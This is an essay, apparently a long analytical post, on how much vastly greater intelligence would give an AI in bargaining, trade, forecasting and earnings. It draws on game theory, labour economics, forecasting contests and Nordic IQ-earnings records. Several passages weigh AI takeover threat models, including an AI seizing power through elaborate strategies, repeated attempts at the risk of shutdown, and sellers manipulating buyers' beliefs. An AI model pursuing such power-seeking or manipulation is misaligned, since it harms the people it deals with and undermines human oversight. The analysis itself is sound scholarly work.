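A mind might run 1,000 times faster than the person it is bargaining with. If it discounts by its own clock, a day of waiting feels to it like almost three years, so its discount rate per calendar day is 1,000 times the person's. It then gets 1/1,001 of the surplus, or 4 cents out of $40. If it discounts by the calendar, it gets half, as a person would.

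Discounting by the calendar seems much more likely for an AI that works for a company. The company forgoes interest at the same rate however fast its software runs, and the AI can do other work while it waits for an answer.

All this assumes that both sides take equally long to make a counteroffer, but a fast machine would take less time than a slow person. Suppose that after refusing an offer, party 1 needs time *t1* to make its own and party 2 needs *t2*. The same two equations then give party 1 a share close to (*r2* × *t2*)/(*r1* × *t1* + *r2* × *t2*) when both times are short. The table shows the results for a machine that runs 1,000 times faster than the person it deals with.

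| How the machine discounts | Both take equally long to make a counteroffer | The machine takes a thousandth as long |
|---|---|---|
| By the calendar | 50% | 99.9% |
| By its own clock | 0.1% | 50% |

The top right-hand case is the worrying one, and probably the most realistic. When the person refuses an offer, they lose a day and the machine loses almost nothing, so the machine can in effect make one take-it-or-leave-it offer after another. The person can escape this without thinking faster, either by having a simple program reply at once with a fixed demand or by buying from someone else.

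Small changes to the model can greatly change the split. Binmore and colleagues describe a version in which each round of delay costs a party a fixed sum instead of a percentage. If waiting costs the machine's owner $2 a round and the other side $1, the owner gets only $1 of the $40, even when moving first. If the costs are reversed, the owner gets all $40.

Binmore and colleagues also note that because money is divisible only into whole cents, the theory allows any split of a dollar between two people with the same discount factor, if it is above 0.99. They judge that real bargaining is not usually like this, but very fast bargaining would be. With one offer a second and a discount rate of 5% a year, the theory allows any split of any surplus below about $6 million. Patience might therefore do little to determine how two fast machines split a surplus.

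### Why foresight can be a handicap

If patience doesn't decide the split, something else must. The economist Thomas Schelling thought it was often the ability to bind oneself. In *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956), he warns against assuming that greater intelligence or skill in debate helps, and writes that such qualities "often have a contrary value".

His example is a buyer who values a house at $20,000. The buyer makes a legally enforceable bet with a third person, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Any higher price would cost him over $21,000 in total, so he won't pay it. The seller can take $16,000 or keep the house. A smarter seller does no better, because the buyer isn't bluffing.

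Schelling also imagines two trucks loaded with dynamite that meet on a road wide enough for only one. Suppose one driver can predict perfectly what the other will do. He will back up whenever he foresees that the other won't, so his skill at prediction lets an opponent who knows about it win by refusing to move.

AI systems might be unusually good at committing to a bargaining position, though. Schelling describes the advantage of bargaining through an agent whose instructions are hard to change. An owner could write a price limit into an AI agent's software and let the other side inspect the code.

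Schelling also thinks the advantage goes to whoever can point to many other negotiations that a concession would harm. A union that deals with many employers can stake its reputation on standing firm, which an employer that deals only with that union can't do. One AI model bargaining with a million customers would be in the union's position, since giving one customer a discount might mean having to give it to all of them.

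These advantages come from the agent's situation, although a clever agent might seek them out. They can also backfire, because if both sides bind themselves to incompatible demands, there is no deal. Dutta (2023) treats such commitment as a third approach to bargaining, alongside Rubinstein's model and models based on reputation.

### When others know that you know more

In the cases so far, both sides knew what they were bargaining over. A much smarter seller would often know more than its customers about what it was selling, and that extra knowledge can hurt the seller.

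The classic demonstration is the economist George Akerlof's *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970), in which owners know how good their used cars are and buyers don't. In his example, restated in dollars, each car is worth between nothing and $20,000 to its owner, with every value equally likely, and 50% more to a buyer. Every car should therefore change hands.

But buyers can't tell the cars apart, so there can be only one price. If the price is $10,000, only owners whose cars are worth less than $10,000 to them will sell. Those cars are worth $5,000 on average to their owners and $7,500 to buyers, so no sensible buyer pays $10,000. If the price drops to $7,500, owners of the better cars no longer sell, and the average value to buyers falls to $5,625. At any price, the average car on offer is worth three quarters of that price to a buyer, so nobody buys. This is *adverse selection*, the risk that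 a better-informed party offers you only the deals that are bad for you.

Akerlof shows that the cars would sell if the owners were as ignorant as the buyers. The owners' extra knowledge prevents these sales, and a superintelligent seller could have the same trouble with everything it offered.

The problem disappears if the gains from trade are large enough. If every car were worth at least twice as much to a buyer as to its owner, they could all sell for $20,000 despite the buyers' ignorance. Similarly, an AI that offered a cure for a disease would find customers even among people who distrusted it.

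Akerlof's examples of ways to make knowledge believable include guarantees, brand names and professional licenses. A merchant who can recognize and guarantee a good car can earn up to the full difference between its value to the owner and its value to the buyer. So superior knowledge can be very profitable, provided someone can hold the knowledgeable party to its word. An AI that can't sign a contract or pay compensation would need an owner to give the guarantee.

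In financial markets the problem is more severe, because a trade based on information alone creates no surplus. In *Information, Trade and Common Knowledge*, Milgrom and Stokey (1982) consider traders who dislike risk and have already made every exchange that benefits them all. Some traders then receive private information. Milgrom and Stokey prove that the traders still can't agree on any further trade if their rationality is common knowledge (everyone knows they are all rational, knows that the others know it, and so on).

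Suppose a share sells for $50 and an AI offers you $52. You know it is buying only because of something it has learned. Then the share is probably worth more than $52, and you should keep it. If the AI raises its offer to $60, you should conclude that the share is worth more than $60. The better the AI's reputation for judging what shares are worth, the less willing you should be to sell to it.

In real markets, people also trade because they need cash or want to reduce a risk, and some overrate their own judgment. A better-informed trader can profit from all of them, as fast traders on exchanges do. But the theorem implies that the profits have to come from these people, so if only well-informed professionals were left in the market, the smartest of them would have nobody to trade with.

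Wei Dai, who writes about decision theory, described a similar problem for cooperation in an argument called "Smart Losers". It uses the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose whether to cooperate or cheat. Here, both get 2 if both cooperate and 0 if both cheat. If only one cooperates, the cooperator loses 10 and the cheat gets 3. Many players meet in random pairs, round after round, and about half the results become public. Anyone caught cheating a player in good standing gets no more cooperation from anybody. Players who care enough about the future stay honest, because cheating gains them 1 now but might lose them 2 in every later round.

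Suppose a few players are smart enough to predict which results will stay secret. They cooperate in the public rounds and cheat in the secret ones. An ordinary player who cooperates with one of them gets 2 half the time and loses 10 the other half, for an average loss of 4. If everyone knows who the smart players are, ordinary players can do better by never cooperating with them. If one player in ten is smart, ordinary players who do this average 1.8 a round. The smart players can then cooperate only with each other, and only in public rounds, so they average about 0.1.

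The smart players lose because others know they are smart. They could hide it, but among people who talk to each other they would have to act stupid nearly all the time and give up most of the benefit. They would do better if all their results were public, because ordinary players could then trust them again and everyone would average 2. Smart players also have no way to be useful in the model. A partner who brought large enough gains might be worth dealing with despite the cheating.

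Being the best can also make you the first target. In a three-way duel, the shooters take turns, in an order drawn by lot, until only one is alive. One always hits, one hits 80% of the time, and one hits 50% of the time. The two better shots aim at each other, since each is the other's greatest danger, and the worst shot does best by firing into the air until one of the other two is dead. The perfect shot then survives 30% of the time, the 80% shot about 18%, and the worst shot about 52%. People might similarly ally against AI systems that they saw as the greatest threat.

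One result points the other way. In 2012 William Press and Freeman Dyson published a paper on the prisoner's dilemma, which is the subject of Edge's *On "Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Contains Strategies That Dominate Any Evolutionary Opponent"*. They proved that when two players meet repeatedly, one of them can force an unequal division of the gains. With Wei Dai's payoffs, the following strategy does it:

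- After a round in which both cooperated, cooperate 88% of the time.
- After being cheated, cooperate 42% of the time.
- After cheating the other player, always cooperate.
- After a round in which both cheated, always cheat.

Over the long run, the extortionist gains three times as much as the opponent, whatever the opponent does. An opponent who adjusts to whatever earns the most will end up cooperating every time and average 0.70 a round, while the extortionist averages 2.11.

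A player who understands the game better can exploit one who merely adapts. But an opponent who realizes this is happening can refuse to cooperate until the terms improve. Both then get nothing, which gives the exploiter a reason to give way. Exploitation therefore depends on the opponent not noticing it, or being unwilling to give up their own gains by refusing.

### Trading with someone who is better at everything

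An AI might become better than people at every kind of work, but economists have known for two centuries that this alone doesn't make trade pointless. The gains from trade come from *comparative advantage*, which depends on what each side has to give up to produce something.

Suppose a machine and a person can each make designs or write letters.

| | Designs per day | Letters per day | Designs given up per letter |
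|---|---|---|---|
| Machine | 100 | 200 | 0.5 |
| Person | 1 | 10 | 0.1 |

The machine is 100 times better than the person at designs and 20 times better at letters. But the machine gives up half a design for each letter it writes, while the person gives up only a tenth of one. Suppose they trade at 0.3 designs per letter. The person spends the day writing 10 letters and gets 3 designs for them, 2 more than they could have made. The machine hands over 3 designs but can make 5 in the time it would have spent writing those letters, so it also gains 2. The total surplus is 4 designs.

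The example shows that a slower party can gain from trade, but not that it can live on what it earns. The machine's owner will never pay more for the person's letters than it would cost to have a machine write them. If machine time is scarce and a machine-day costs $10,000, a letter is worth up to $50 and the person can earn up to $500 a day. If a machine-day costs $10, a letter is worth at most 5 cents and the person can earn at most 50 cents a day. Trade still benefits both sides, but the person will starve without other income.

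Much of the recent dispute over AI and wages is about which of these prices is more realistic. The economics writer Noah Smith argued in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* (2024) that computing power will always be limited, so it will go to its most valuable uses and leave well-paid work for people. Matthew Barnett of the research group Epoch AI disagreed in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* (2025). (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do any mental work a person can.) He accepted the theory of comparative advantage but pointed out that it doesn't guarantee that wages will stay above any particular level. If the supply of machine workers grows much faster than the supply of land and other resources that all workers need, wages can fall very far.

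The economist Pascual Restrepo takes a middle position in *We Won't Be Missed* (2025). In his model, wages tend toward the cost of the computing that could do the same work, and workers' share of all income shrinks toward zero. Wages could be high or low, depending on how much computing it takes to replace a person and what else that computing could do. Theory alone doesn't determine either.

Machines might also outbid people for things that people need. Comparative advantage implies that people can gain by trading with a machine that already exists, but they could still be worse off than if it didn't exist. If data centers and power plants can pay more for land than farmers can, food becomes more expensive even for people who never deal with an AI. Landowners would gain and renters would lose.

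Dealing with a slow partner also takes up the machine's time. In the example, the whole surplus is 4 designs, which is 4% of the machine's daily output, or just under an hour of its time. If explaining the work to the person and checking the letters takes longer than that, no price makes the deal worthwhile. If the machine becomes ten times faster at both tasks, a letter still takes it as long as half a design and the surplus is still 4 designs, but it can now make 4 designs in under 6 minutes. As machines improve, they have less time to deal with a person before the trade stops being worthwhile, unless the person's work becomes more valuable too. This may be the most serious of the limits, because it gets worse as machines get faster, even if machine time stays expensive.

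### What the models take for granted

The $40 ceiling holds only if the buyer can refuse without harm. Suppose the buyer has scrapped its old equipment and will lose $200 if the part doesn't arrive. It will pay up to $300 for a part it values at $100, and the seller can gain $240. A patient supplier could sell cheaply until its customers depended on it and then raise the price. Customers who foresee this can protect themselves with long contracts or a second supplier.

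Customers who are each free to refuse a product may still all buy it and end up worse off. Suppose two rival firms each earn $50 million a year. If only one uses a new AI system, it earns $100 million and the other earns $10 million. If both use it, each earns $50 million again. The supplier charges each firm $39 million. Each firm is better off buying whether or not the other does, because it keeps $61 million instead of $50 million if the other stays out, and $11 million instead of $10 million if the other buys. So both buy, each ends up $39 million poorer than before, and the supplier collects $78 million for a product that has created no surplus, without tricking or forcing anyone. For an AI company, this seems a more plausible route to great wealth than brilliant haggling, at least in businesses where the reward goes to whoever is ahead.

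Trade theory also assumes that property is secure. A party strong enough to take what it wants has no need to buy it, and its gain depends on what it would lose by taking it. The Spanish in Mexico kept their treaties with local allies only while they needed those allies. As long as courts and police can enforce their decisions, they can make trading a better option than taking for an AI system or its owner.

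Finally, people have to notice a bad deal. If a seller can persuade the buyer that the $100 part is worth $150, the buyer may pay $140 for it. The seller gains $80, twice the surplus, and the buyer loses $40. Someone who buys parts every week will soon find out and go elsewhere, but someone who buys a pension or medical advice may not find out for decades, if ever. In those markets a much smarter seller could take far more than theory allows, limited mainly by how much money the buyer has. Tests in which AI agents bargain and shop give some early evidence of how often buyers accept such deals.

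## How far unpredictability limits the value of better thinking

Anyone who wants to dominate an industry or take over a government has to choose actions whose value depends on years of later events, most of which nobody can foresee. Bargaining models mostly avoid this problem by assuming that people know what a deal is worth to them. Greater intelligence will add little to such long-range plans if it doesn't help the planner see much further ahead.

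The computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman made this argument in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* (2022). They doubt that an AI could seize power through "3-dimensional chess", their name for strategies too elaborate for people to follow.

### The AI engineer and the AI chief executive

Barak and Edelman sort goals by how soon someone can judge the result. Designing a bridge is a short-term goal, because an engineer can test the design before anyone builds it. Raising a company's value over the next decade is a long-term goal, because nobody can assess a strategy for doing so with confidence until the company has tried it. Barak and Edelman accept that future AI systems could process information far better than people, but they expect this to help a lot with short-term goals and much less with long-term ones, so an AI engineer would have a larger advantage over a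 human engineer than an AI chief executive would have over a human one.

Barak and Edelman also think that people who fear an AI takeover make the wrong comparison, because an AI with long-term plans would face people helped by AI systems with short-term goals. They imagine two firms, one run entirely by AI and the other with a human chief executive whose engineers and advisers are AI systems. The firms differ only in who leads them, and Barak and Edelman think AI has the least to add in that role.

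The human chief executive can also check the advice. If an AI adviser suggests selling a product at a loss to gain market share, the board can follow the reasoning and see whether market share grows. An AI chief executive might have a strategy like a chess program's queen sacrifice, which can be justified only by a huge tree of possible moves and replies. The board would have to trust it blindly, and Barak and Edelman think a savvy board probably wouldn't. They also note that in Swedish records, politicians and chief executives scored lower than doctors on cognitive tests.

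Grace also lists some advantages that AI agents would keep over people who use AI tools. Developers might not be able to build some abilities into a mere tool. An agent can consider the final goal in every part of a job, while a tool handles only its own part. Agents also avoid the delay of operating a separate tool, but Grace thinks this matters mostly for quick, minor tasks. For example, someone fast at mental arithmetic may buy cheaper groceries but probably won't make better large financial decisions, because everyone uses a calculator for those.

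One reader of Barak and Edelman's essay objected that scientists have long-term goals too. The mathematician Richard Hamilton outlined a way to prove the Poincaré conjecture, a problem about three-dimensional shapes, and Grigori Perelman later completed the proof. Many chief executives, by contrast, plan only for the next quarter. I think the objection is right, and it suggests that the length of a plan isn't what limits the value of intelligence.

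Unlike a proof, in which each step stays true however many steps follow it, a business plan can fail because a rival cuts its prices or a government changes the law. A longer plan leaves more time for such things to happen.

### How foresight runs out

Elaborate computer models predict the weather a few days ahead much better than simple rules do, but their advantage shrinks for longer forecasts until they do no better than the average for the time of year. Barak and Edelman think economic forecasts follow a similar pattern. They quote the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock, who advises people to skip questions that a rule of thumb can answer and questions that nobody can answer, and to work on the ones in between.

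When forecast errors grow exponentially, even large gains in precision extend a forecast only a little. Suppose the error starts at *e*, doubles every *T* days, and makes the forecast useless when it reaches *E*. The forecast is then useful for *T* × log₂(*E*/*e*) days. Measuring the starting conditions a thousand times more precisely adds log₂(1,000), or about ten, doubling periods. If errors double every two days, that is about 20 more days, while a millionfold improvement adds about 40.

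Some systems are harder to predict because small errors grow faster than large ones. Suppose the first halving of the starting error extends the forecast by two days, the next adds one day, the next half a day, and so on. The total gain then never reaches four days, however precise the measurements become.

This calculation is about measurement, which intelligence alone doesn't supply. A smarter forecaster with the same thermometers can gain only by using the readings better, though that gain could be large where people use their data badly. The length of the doubling period also matters a lot, since ten periods of five years would be half a century. Barak and Edelman don't estimate that length for business or politics, so their argument gives a good reason to expect diminishing returns but doesn't show how soon they set in.

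### Where there is room to do better

Grace asks the same question about tasks in general, using "headroom" to mean how much better than now anyone could do them. Tic-tac-toe has none, because good human players already never lose. People can also solve a Rubik's cube reliably. Grace guesses that forks are already 95% as good as they can be, so although a machine might think of improvements more than twice as fast as human designers, it couldn't make a fork twice as good. Long-range weather forecasting may also have little headroom, but because it is too hard for anyone.

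Grace expects more room for improvement where progress depends on thinking speed, or where people use clumsy methods. Before anyone built a calculator, people could have guessed that machines would be much better at arithmetic, because humans can hold only a few digits in their heads. She says she thinks about macroeconomics using intuitions about water. A mind with methods designed for the subject might do far better.

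Contests also have headroom in one sense, because a player can always gain from being better than the opponent. But the prize doesn't grow, and the opponent can improve too. Grace imagines superb AI prosecutors facing superb AI defense lawyers, with trials turning out much as they do now. Overall she guesses there is a lot of headroom, but says this isn't obvious.

Barak and Edelman suspect that greater intelligence adds little to persuasion. They point out that being smarter than a dog doesn't help much in getting it to give up a bone. That is true of argument, but a person can also offer the dog a steak in exchange.

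### Trying to predict how lives turn out

*Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020) reports on the Fragile Families Challenge, which tested how much predictions of people's lives could be improved. The Challenge used a long-running study of children born in large US cities around 2000. Interviewers had questioned the parents, and later the teachers and children, at intervals from the child's birth to age 9. The data covered 4,242 families, with 12,942 variables for each.

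The challenge was to predict six outcomes at age 15:

- the child's school grades
- the child's "grit", or perseverance
- whether the family had been evicted
- how much material hardship it suffered
- whether the child's main caregiver had been laid off
- whether the caregiver had taken part in job training

The organizers released these outcomes for half of the families and withheld the rest for scoring. In 2017, 160 teams submitted predictions, many using machine learning.

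Salganik and colleagues scored the predictions by R², where 0 means no better than guessing the average for every family and 1 means perfect. The best teams scored about 0.2 for grades and material hardship and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. With an R² of 0.2, the typical error is only about 11% smaller than it would be from guessing the average, and with 0.05 it is about 2.5% smaller.

The best entries were only slightly better than a simple model with four variables: the mother's race or ethnicity, education and marital status at the child's birth, and the outcome being predicted, or something close to it, measured at age 9. Many teams did worse than this model.

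The teams used varied methods but made similar predictions. Even the two most different sets of predictions were closer to each other than the best set was to the actual outcomes, and every team predicted poorly for the same families. We would expect this if the data lacked the information needed to predict the outcomes.

Better data might contain more of the information needed to predict these outcomes. The organizers had removed genetic and geographic information for privacy reasons. The teams also had outcomes for only about 2,100 families to learn from, with six times as many variables, so any method would have struggled to tell weak patterns from coincidences. Salganik and colleagues warn that predictability probably varies with the outcome, the data and the group of people. Their result is good evidence that cleverness can't make up for missing information, but weaker evidence that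 lives are unpredictable in principle.

### When a small edge is enough

*Why should we assume that vastly increased intelligence results in vastly increased power?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, suggests that when information is lacking, a vastly smarter AI might only find an action with a 48% chance of success where a human would find one with 45%.

Three percentage points can still be worth a lot. Suppose each success earns $1.20 and each failure costs $1. A decision-maker who succeeds 45% of the time loses an average of 1 cent per decision and eventually goes bankrupt, while a smarter one who succeeds 48% of the time gains an average of 5.6 cents.

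Repetition makes a small edge more reliable. Someone with a 52% chance of winning each even-money bet has a 52% chance of being ahead after one bet, about 62% after 100, and about 89% after 1,000. (In 1,000 bets they win 520 on average, with an SD of about 16, so finishing with 500 or fewer wins takes unusually bad luck.)

This works only if the bets are independent. If all 1,000 depend on the same mistaken theory of the economy, they may all fail together. Opportunities can also run out. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (July 2026) describes a man whose AI had turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on Kalshi, a market where people bet on future events. He said he could not repeat that growth and reach $200 billion, because his AI had already taken the easy money and other people's AIs were competing for the rest.

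A small edge is most valuable to someone who makes many similar decisions, such as an insurer or a large retailer. It is much less valuable in a single major venture like a coup, where a 52% chance of success still leaves a 48% chance of failure.

Another reader of Barak and Edelman replied that an AI "has only to find ONE instance" of a strategy that gives it a large advantage over humans. This is a fair objection to the essay's confident title, since some strategies could work even if most don't. But the AI also has to survive its failures. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success and a 5% chance of getting the AI permanently shut down, an AI that keeps trying has only a one-in-six chance of succeeding before it is shut down.

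The best opportunities may not require long-range foresight. Barak and Edelman count hacking among the short-term skills at which AI could excel. They hope people with AI tools could prevent many break-ins by proving mathematically that important software is secure.

Luck also reduces the advantage of being better than a rival. Suppose each side's result in a contest is its skill plus some luck, and one side leads by 1 point in skill. If each side's luck has a standard deviation of 1 point, the better side wins about 76% of the time. If the standard deviation is 10 points, it wins only about 53%. A side with a much larger lead would still win nearly every contest, so luck protects people better against slightly smarter rivals than against vastly smarter ones.

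### Changing events instead of predicting them

A planner can also act to make events more predictable. For example, a driver can predict where a car will end up because the driver is steering it, though nobody could predict this if no one were at the wheel.

Suppose random events push a project 1 unit off course every week, and any existing deviation doubles each week. After ten weeks without correction, the project is 1,023 units off course. A manager who removes 90% of the existing deviation each week before the next push can keep the project within 1.25 units of its course without foreseeing anything ten weeks ahead.

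The chance to make small, regular corrections helps a fast AI, which can watch a project constantly, more than a committee that meets every ten weeks. But people with AI tools can also react quickly, and these corrections don't require a strategy beyond human understanding. Whoever manages the project also needs the authority to make them, and other people may be steering it toward a different outcome.

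### What has changed since 2022

When Barak and Edelman were writing, *reinforcement learning*, which trains a system by rewarding success, had worked mainly in games. They argued that it could struggle elsewhere because, if the reward comes only at the end of a task and any step may lead to a dead end, the chance of reaching the reward shrinks exponentially with the number of steps. With a 1% chance of a dead end at each step, a system gets through 100 steps 37% of the time, but 1,000 steps only about once in 23,000 attempts.

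They therefore expected developers to train powerful systems on short-term objectives, such as predicting the next word of a text. Developers still do this, but they now also routinely use reinforcement learning to train language models on mathematics, programming and multi-step tasks. This training has helped produce AI agents that can do a day's programming, so the essay's description of reinforcement learning as having little success outside games is out of date.

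A model that has already learned from a vast amount of text starts out making fewer mistakes, so the same arithmetic gives it better odds. If it has a 0.1% chance of a dead end at each step, it gets through 1,000 steps 37% of the time. With software, developers can also return to an earlier position and let the system try something else, an advantage that Barak and Edelman noticed in chess.

They also suggested that developers might extract safe short-term parts from an AI with long-term goals. Edelman conceded in a LessWrong discussion of *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* that this would more likely than not be extremely hard.

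These changes weaken their expectations about training more than their main argument. A day of programming is still short-term work in their sense, because someone can test the program when it is finished. Nobody can rerun ten years of a company's history to see whether another strategy would have worked better. Trials of AI systems that manage real businesses are a more direct test, though none has lasted anywhere near ten years.

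### AI against expert forecasters

Forecasting directly tests how much room there is to improve on human judgment. In 2025, Narayanan (who also worked on the Fragile Families paper) and Kapoor predicted that AI would not be able to meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections. They thought that people were already near the limit because most of the remaining error was unavoidable. Astral Codex Ten calls the prediction "a great test case", because AI that far surpassed the best humans at forecasting might do the same in other skills.

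The forecasting site Metaculus regularly runs a contest between AI bots and a team of ten professional forecasters. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the scores of the top bots as a team. A score of zero would mean a tie with the professionals. The last column converts each score into the probability the bots typically gave the actual outcome if the professionals gave it 50%.

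| Season | Bots' score against the professionals | Bots' probability, if the professionals gave 50% |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | 45% |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | 46% |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | 42% |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 | 41% |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | 49.4% |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | 49.9% |

The summer gap is far too small to distinguish from chance. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot. Adding more bots didn't help, since a team of all 274 scored −12.08.

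The Metaculus Cup is a separate forecasting contest open to both humans and bots. In July 2026, Metaculus forecasters gave a bot a 15% chance of winning the summer cup. According to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026), a bot won the seasonal cup for the first time that year. One tournament involves a lot of luck, so the win is better evidence that bots are among the top forecasters than that they are the best.

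The Forecasting Research Institute compares AI with *superforecasters*, people with exceptional forecasting records. It uses the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability given and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. In the institute's *How well can large language models predict the future*, the best model scored 0.101 and superforecasters scored 0.081. By July 2026, its *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* listed several systems whose accuracy was not statistically distinguishable from that of superforecasters.

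The human scores came from 2024, and the institute had to adjust for the different questions that later AI systems answered. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that those superforecasters, who normally work in teams and update their answers often, worked largely alone and rarely updated. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the result, but the objection is reasonable. The Metaculus contest doesn't rely on old human scores, and humans and AI systems also came out about equal there.

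Matching the best human forecasters doesn't show where the limit on accuracy is. If every event on a test had a true probability of 9%, even a perfect forecaster would average a Brier score of about 0.082. A score of 0.081 could therefore be close to the best possible or far from it, depending on how random the events are.

Market prices seem to leave some room for better forecasts, though perhaps not much on popular questions. ForecastBench shows forecasters the current price on some questions taken from prediction markets. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) examined 527 forecasters on the benchmark and found none, human or AI, that clearly beat the price it was given, perhaps because little improvement was possible. But Good Judgment reports that superforecasters have consistently beaten the market on US interest-rate decisions, and some bots have apparently made a lot of money from less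 closely watched bets.

The forecaster Robert de Neufville, who works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, changed his mind about AI within a year. In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), he writes that an AI can do research in half an hour that would take him a week. For one question, Preseen's system read Ethiopian election results in Amharic. He doesn't think such systems are close to the limit of what they can do, since some of their faults, such as failing to open certain web pages, look easy to fix.

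Cheap forecasts would be useful even if accuracy stopped improving. Astral Codex Ten paid $8 for an AI forecast that took five minutes, while a team of superforecasters can cost thousands of dollars and take weeks. A firm could afford $8 forecasts for thousands of small decisions, where a slight advantage in each adds up.

Planning requires a harder kind of forecast, though, because choosing between two actions means predicting what would happen after each. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that AI systems did significantly worse on such conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier. The experts Alexander spoke to in November 2026 thought AI was still behind top superforecasters on conditional questions.

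Cause and effect are also hard to tell apart. A bad economy might follow an opposition victory because the economy was already bad and helped the opposition win. Nobody can rerun the election to find out, so the institute is testing AI on Freeciv, a computer strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved position, change one decision and compare the outcomes.

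## Population records: test scores, earnings, high office and inventors' profits

A person can be excellent at forecasting or programming without turning that skill into income or high office. The best evidence on how often people turn ability into either comes from the Nordic countries, where the armed forces tested the intelligence of most young men at about 18 and tax offices later recorded their earnings. The men took the tests before university and work, so a good job can't have caused a good score, though a good upbringing might have caused both.

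Researchers usually report the scores on a nine-point scale, where 5 is the middle and each point is about half a standard deviation. The written test covers reasoning, vocabulary, and spatial or technical problems, but not skill at dealing with people, which is also part of cognitive capability.

### Do the best-paid men score highest?

*The plateauing of cognitive ability among top earners* (Keuschnigg, van de Rijt and Bol, 2023) compared the cognitive ability scores and wages of about 59,000 Swedish men, averaging each man's wages over 11 years around the age of 40. Average scores rose clearly with wages up to about €60,000 a year, then leveled off at about 1 SD above the mean. The top 1% of earners scored slightly lower than the men just below them. Scores also leveled off, though less sharply, among men in the most prestigious jobs.

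Keuschnigg and colleagues expected this pattern because they think ability matters less near the top than family background and *cumulative advantage*, the process by which early success, even if lucky, brings further success. Oikofuge's *Keuschnigg et al.: The Plateauing of Cognitive Ability Among Top Earners* explains Jerker Denrell and Chengwei Liu's 2012 model, which underlies this idea. Simulated people try repeatedly to succeed, and each success makes the next more likely. This barely helps the most skilled, because they would have succeeded nearly every time anyway. Moderately skilled people are far more common, and enough of them get lucky early to outnumber the most skilled at the very top.

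A simpler example gives the same result. Suppose 1,000 doctors average 1.2 SD above the mean in ability and all earn €90,000. Another 1,000 people, who average 0.8 SD, start companies. Ten of them make €1 million a year and the rest make €40,000. The highest earners are less able on average than the doctors, because only the riskier career can lead to €1 million.

Terviö (2023), in *On the Shape of the Ability-Earnings Relation*, repeated the analysis with Finnish records and found no leveling off. In both countries, average scores are flat across the lowest-paid 40% of men and then rise. The two curves look very similar until the top tenth of earners, where the Swedish curve goes flat and the Finnish one gets steeper. Finnish men in the top 1% of earners scored, on average, at the 80th percentile of the test, 12 percentiles higher than men at the 90th percentile of earnings, who scored only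 8 percentiles higher than men at the 80th.

Bernt Bratsberg, Ole Rogeberg and Terviö then studied over 350,000 men in each of Finland and Norway. According to their summary, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *IQ matters more at the very top*, test scores and earnings are related in very similar ways in the two countries. The top 1% of earners score on average about 1 SD higher than men with median earnings, and average scores rise most steeply near the top of the earnings ranking. Some high-scoring men earn very little, but almost none of the top earners have the lowest scores.

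So all three countries put the top 1% of earners roughly 1 SD above the middle. The dispute is over whether the men just beneath them are equally able. The Swedish and Finnish studies differ in several ways that might explain it:

| | Sweden | Finland |
|---|---|---|
| Men studied | 59,387 who started work in 1991–2003 | 336,000 born in 1962–74 |
| When they took the test | Before military service | In the first weeks of service |
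| Share of men with scores | About 94% | About 80% |
| Income counted | Wages | Wages and business income |
| Age when earning it | About 35–45 | 35–45 |

The Swedish result is unlikely to be due to chance. Wash Park Prophet's *Are the best-paying jobs with the highest prestige done by individuals* (2023) notes that the top 1% of the sample is about 590 men, but an average over that many men has a standard error of only about 0.04 SD. That is too small to hide a steep rise, though it could account for part of the slight dip at the very top.

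The kind of income counted is a more promising explanation, because a successful business owner who takes dividends instead of a salary can seem to earn less than he does. But Terviö found that leaving out business income made little difference in Finland. He also suggests that some future high earners in Sweden may have tried less hard on the test. The men missing from the Finnish records probably don't explain the difference, since over 85% of the top tenth of earners took the test.

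The blogger persistentruminator, in *IQ & Income*, thinks the explanation is career stage. In the Swedish data, average ability seems to keep rising with pay among men 20 years into their careers, but not among those 10 years in. Career stage can't be the whole explanation, because both main results use pay at about the same ages. The way the researchers chose the Swedish sample might matter more. Of the about 670,000 men who started work in Sweden in those years, fewer than one in ten met all the study's conditions.

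In 2023 Terviö called the difference "a mystery". The Finnish and Norwegian results agree and cover about twelve times as many men as the Swedish data, so the Swedish plateau seems more likely to come from something particular to Sweden or its data than from a general rule about high earners.

### How able we should expect top earners to be

The best-paid 1% of men average 1 SD above the mean (an IQ of 115). Even without a plateau, we would expect a modest average like this if many things besides intelligence help men earn more, as in Lewis's model of wealth.

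Suppose that ability and earnings both follow bell curves and have a correlation of 0.4. To be in the top 1%, a man has to earn at least 2.33 SD more than average, and the men who do so average 2.67 SD. Their average ability is therefore 0.4 × 2.67, or about 1.07 SD above the mean. (Real pay has a longer upper tail than a bell curve, so "earnings" here means a man's rank in pay, converted to a bell curve.)

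A modest average at the top therefore doesn't mean that extra ability stops being useful. On the same assumptions, a man's chance of reaching the top 1% rises steeply with his ability:

| Ability | Chance of being in the top 1% of earners |
|---|---|
| Average | 0.6% |
| 1 SD above average | 1.8% |
| 2 SD above average | 4.8% |
| 3 SD above average | 11% |

A man 3 SD above average in ability is about 20 times as likely to be a top earner as a man of average ability. But only one man in 740 is that able, so such men make up about 2% of top earners. About one top earner in eight would be below average in ability.

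To learn whether intelligence brings success, we need to start with people's test scores at 18 and see how they do later, rather than start with top earners and look back at their scores. Most top earners are fairly bright and few are brilliant, yet brilliant 18-year-olds reach the top far more often than others do. When Terviö grouped Finnish men by test score instead of by pay, average earnings rose across the whole range of scores, and slightly faster near the top.

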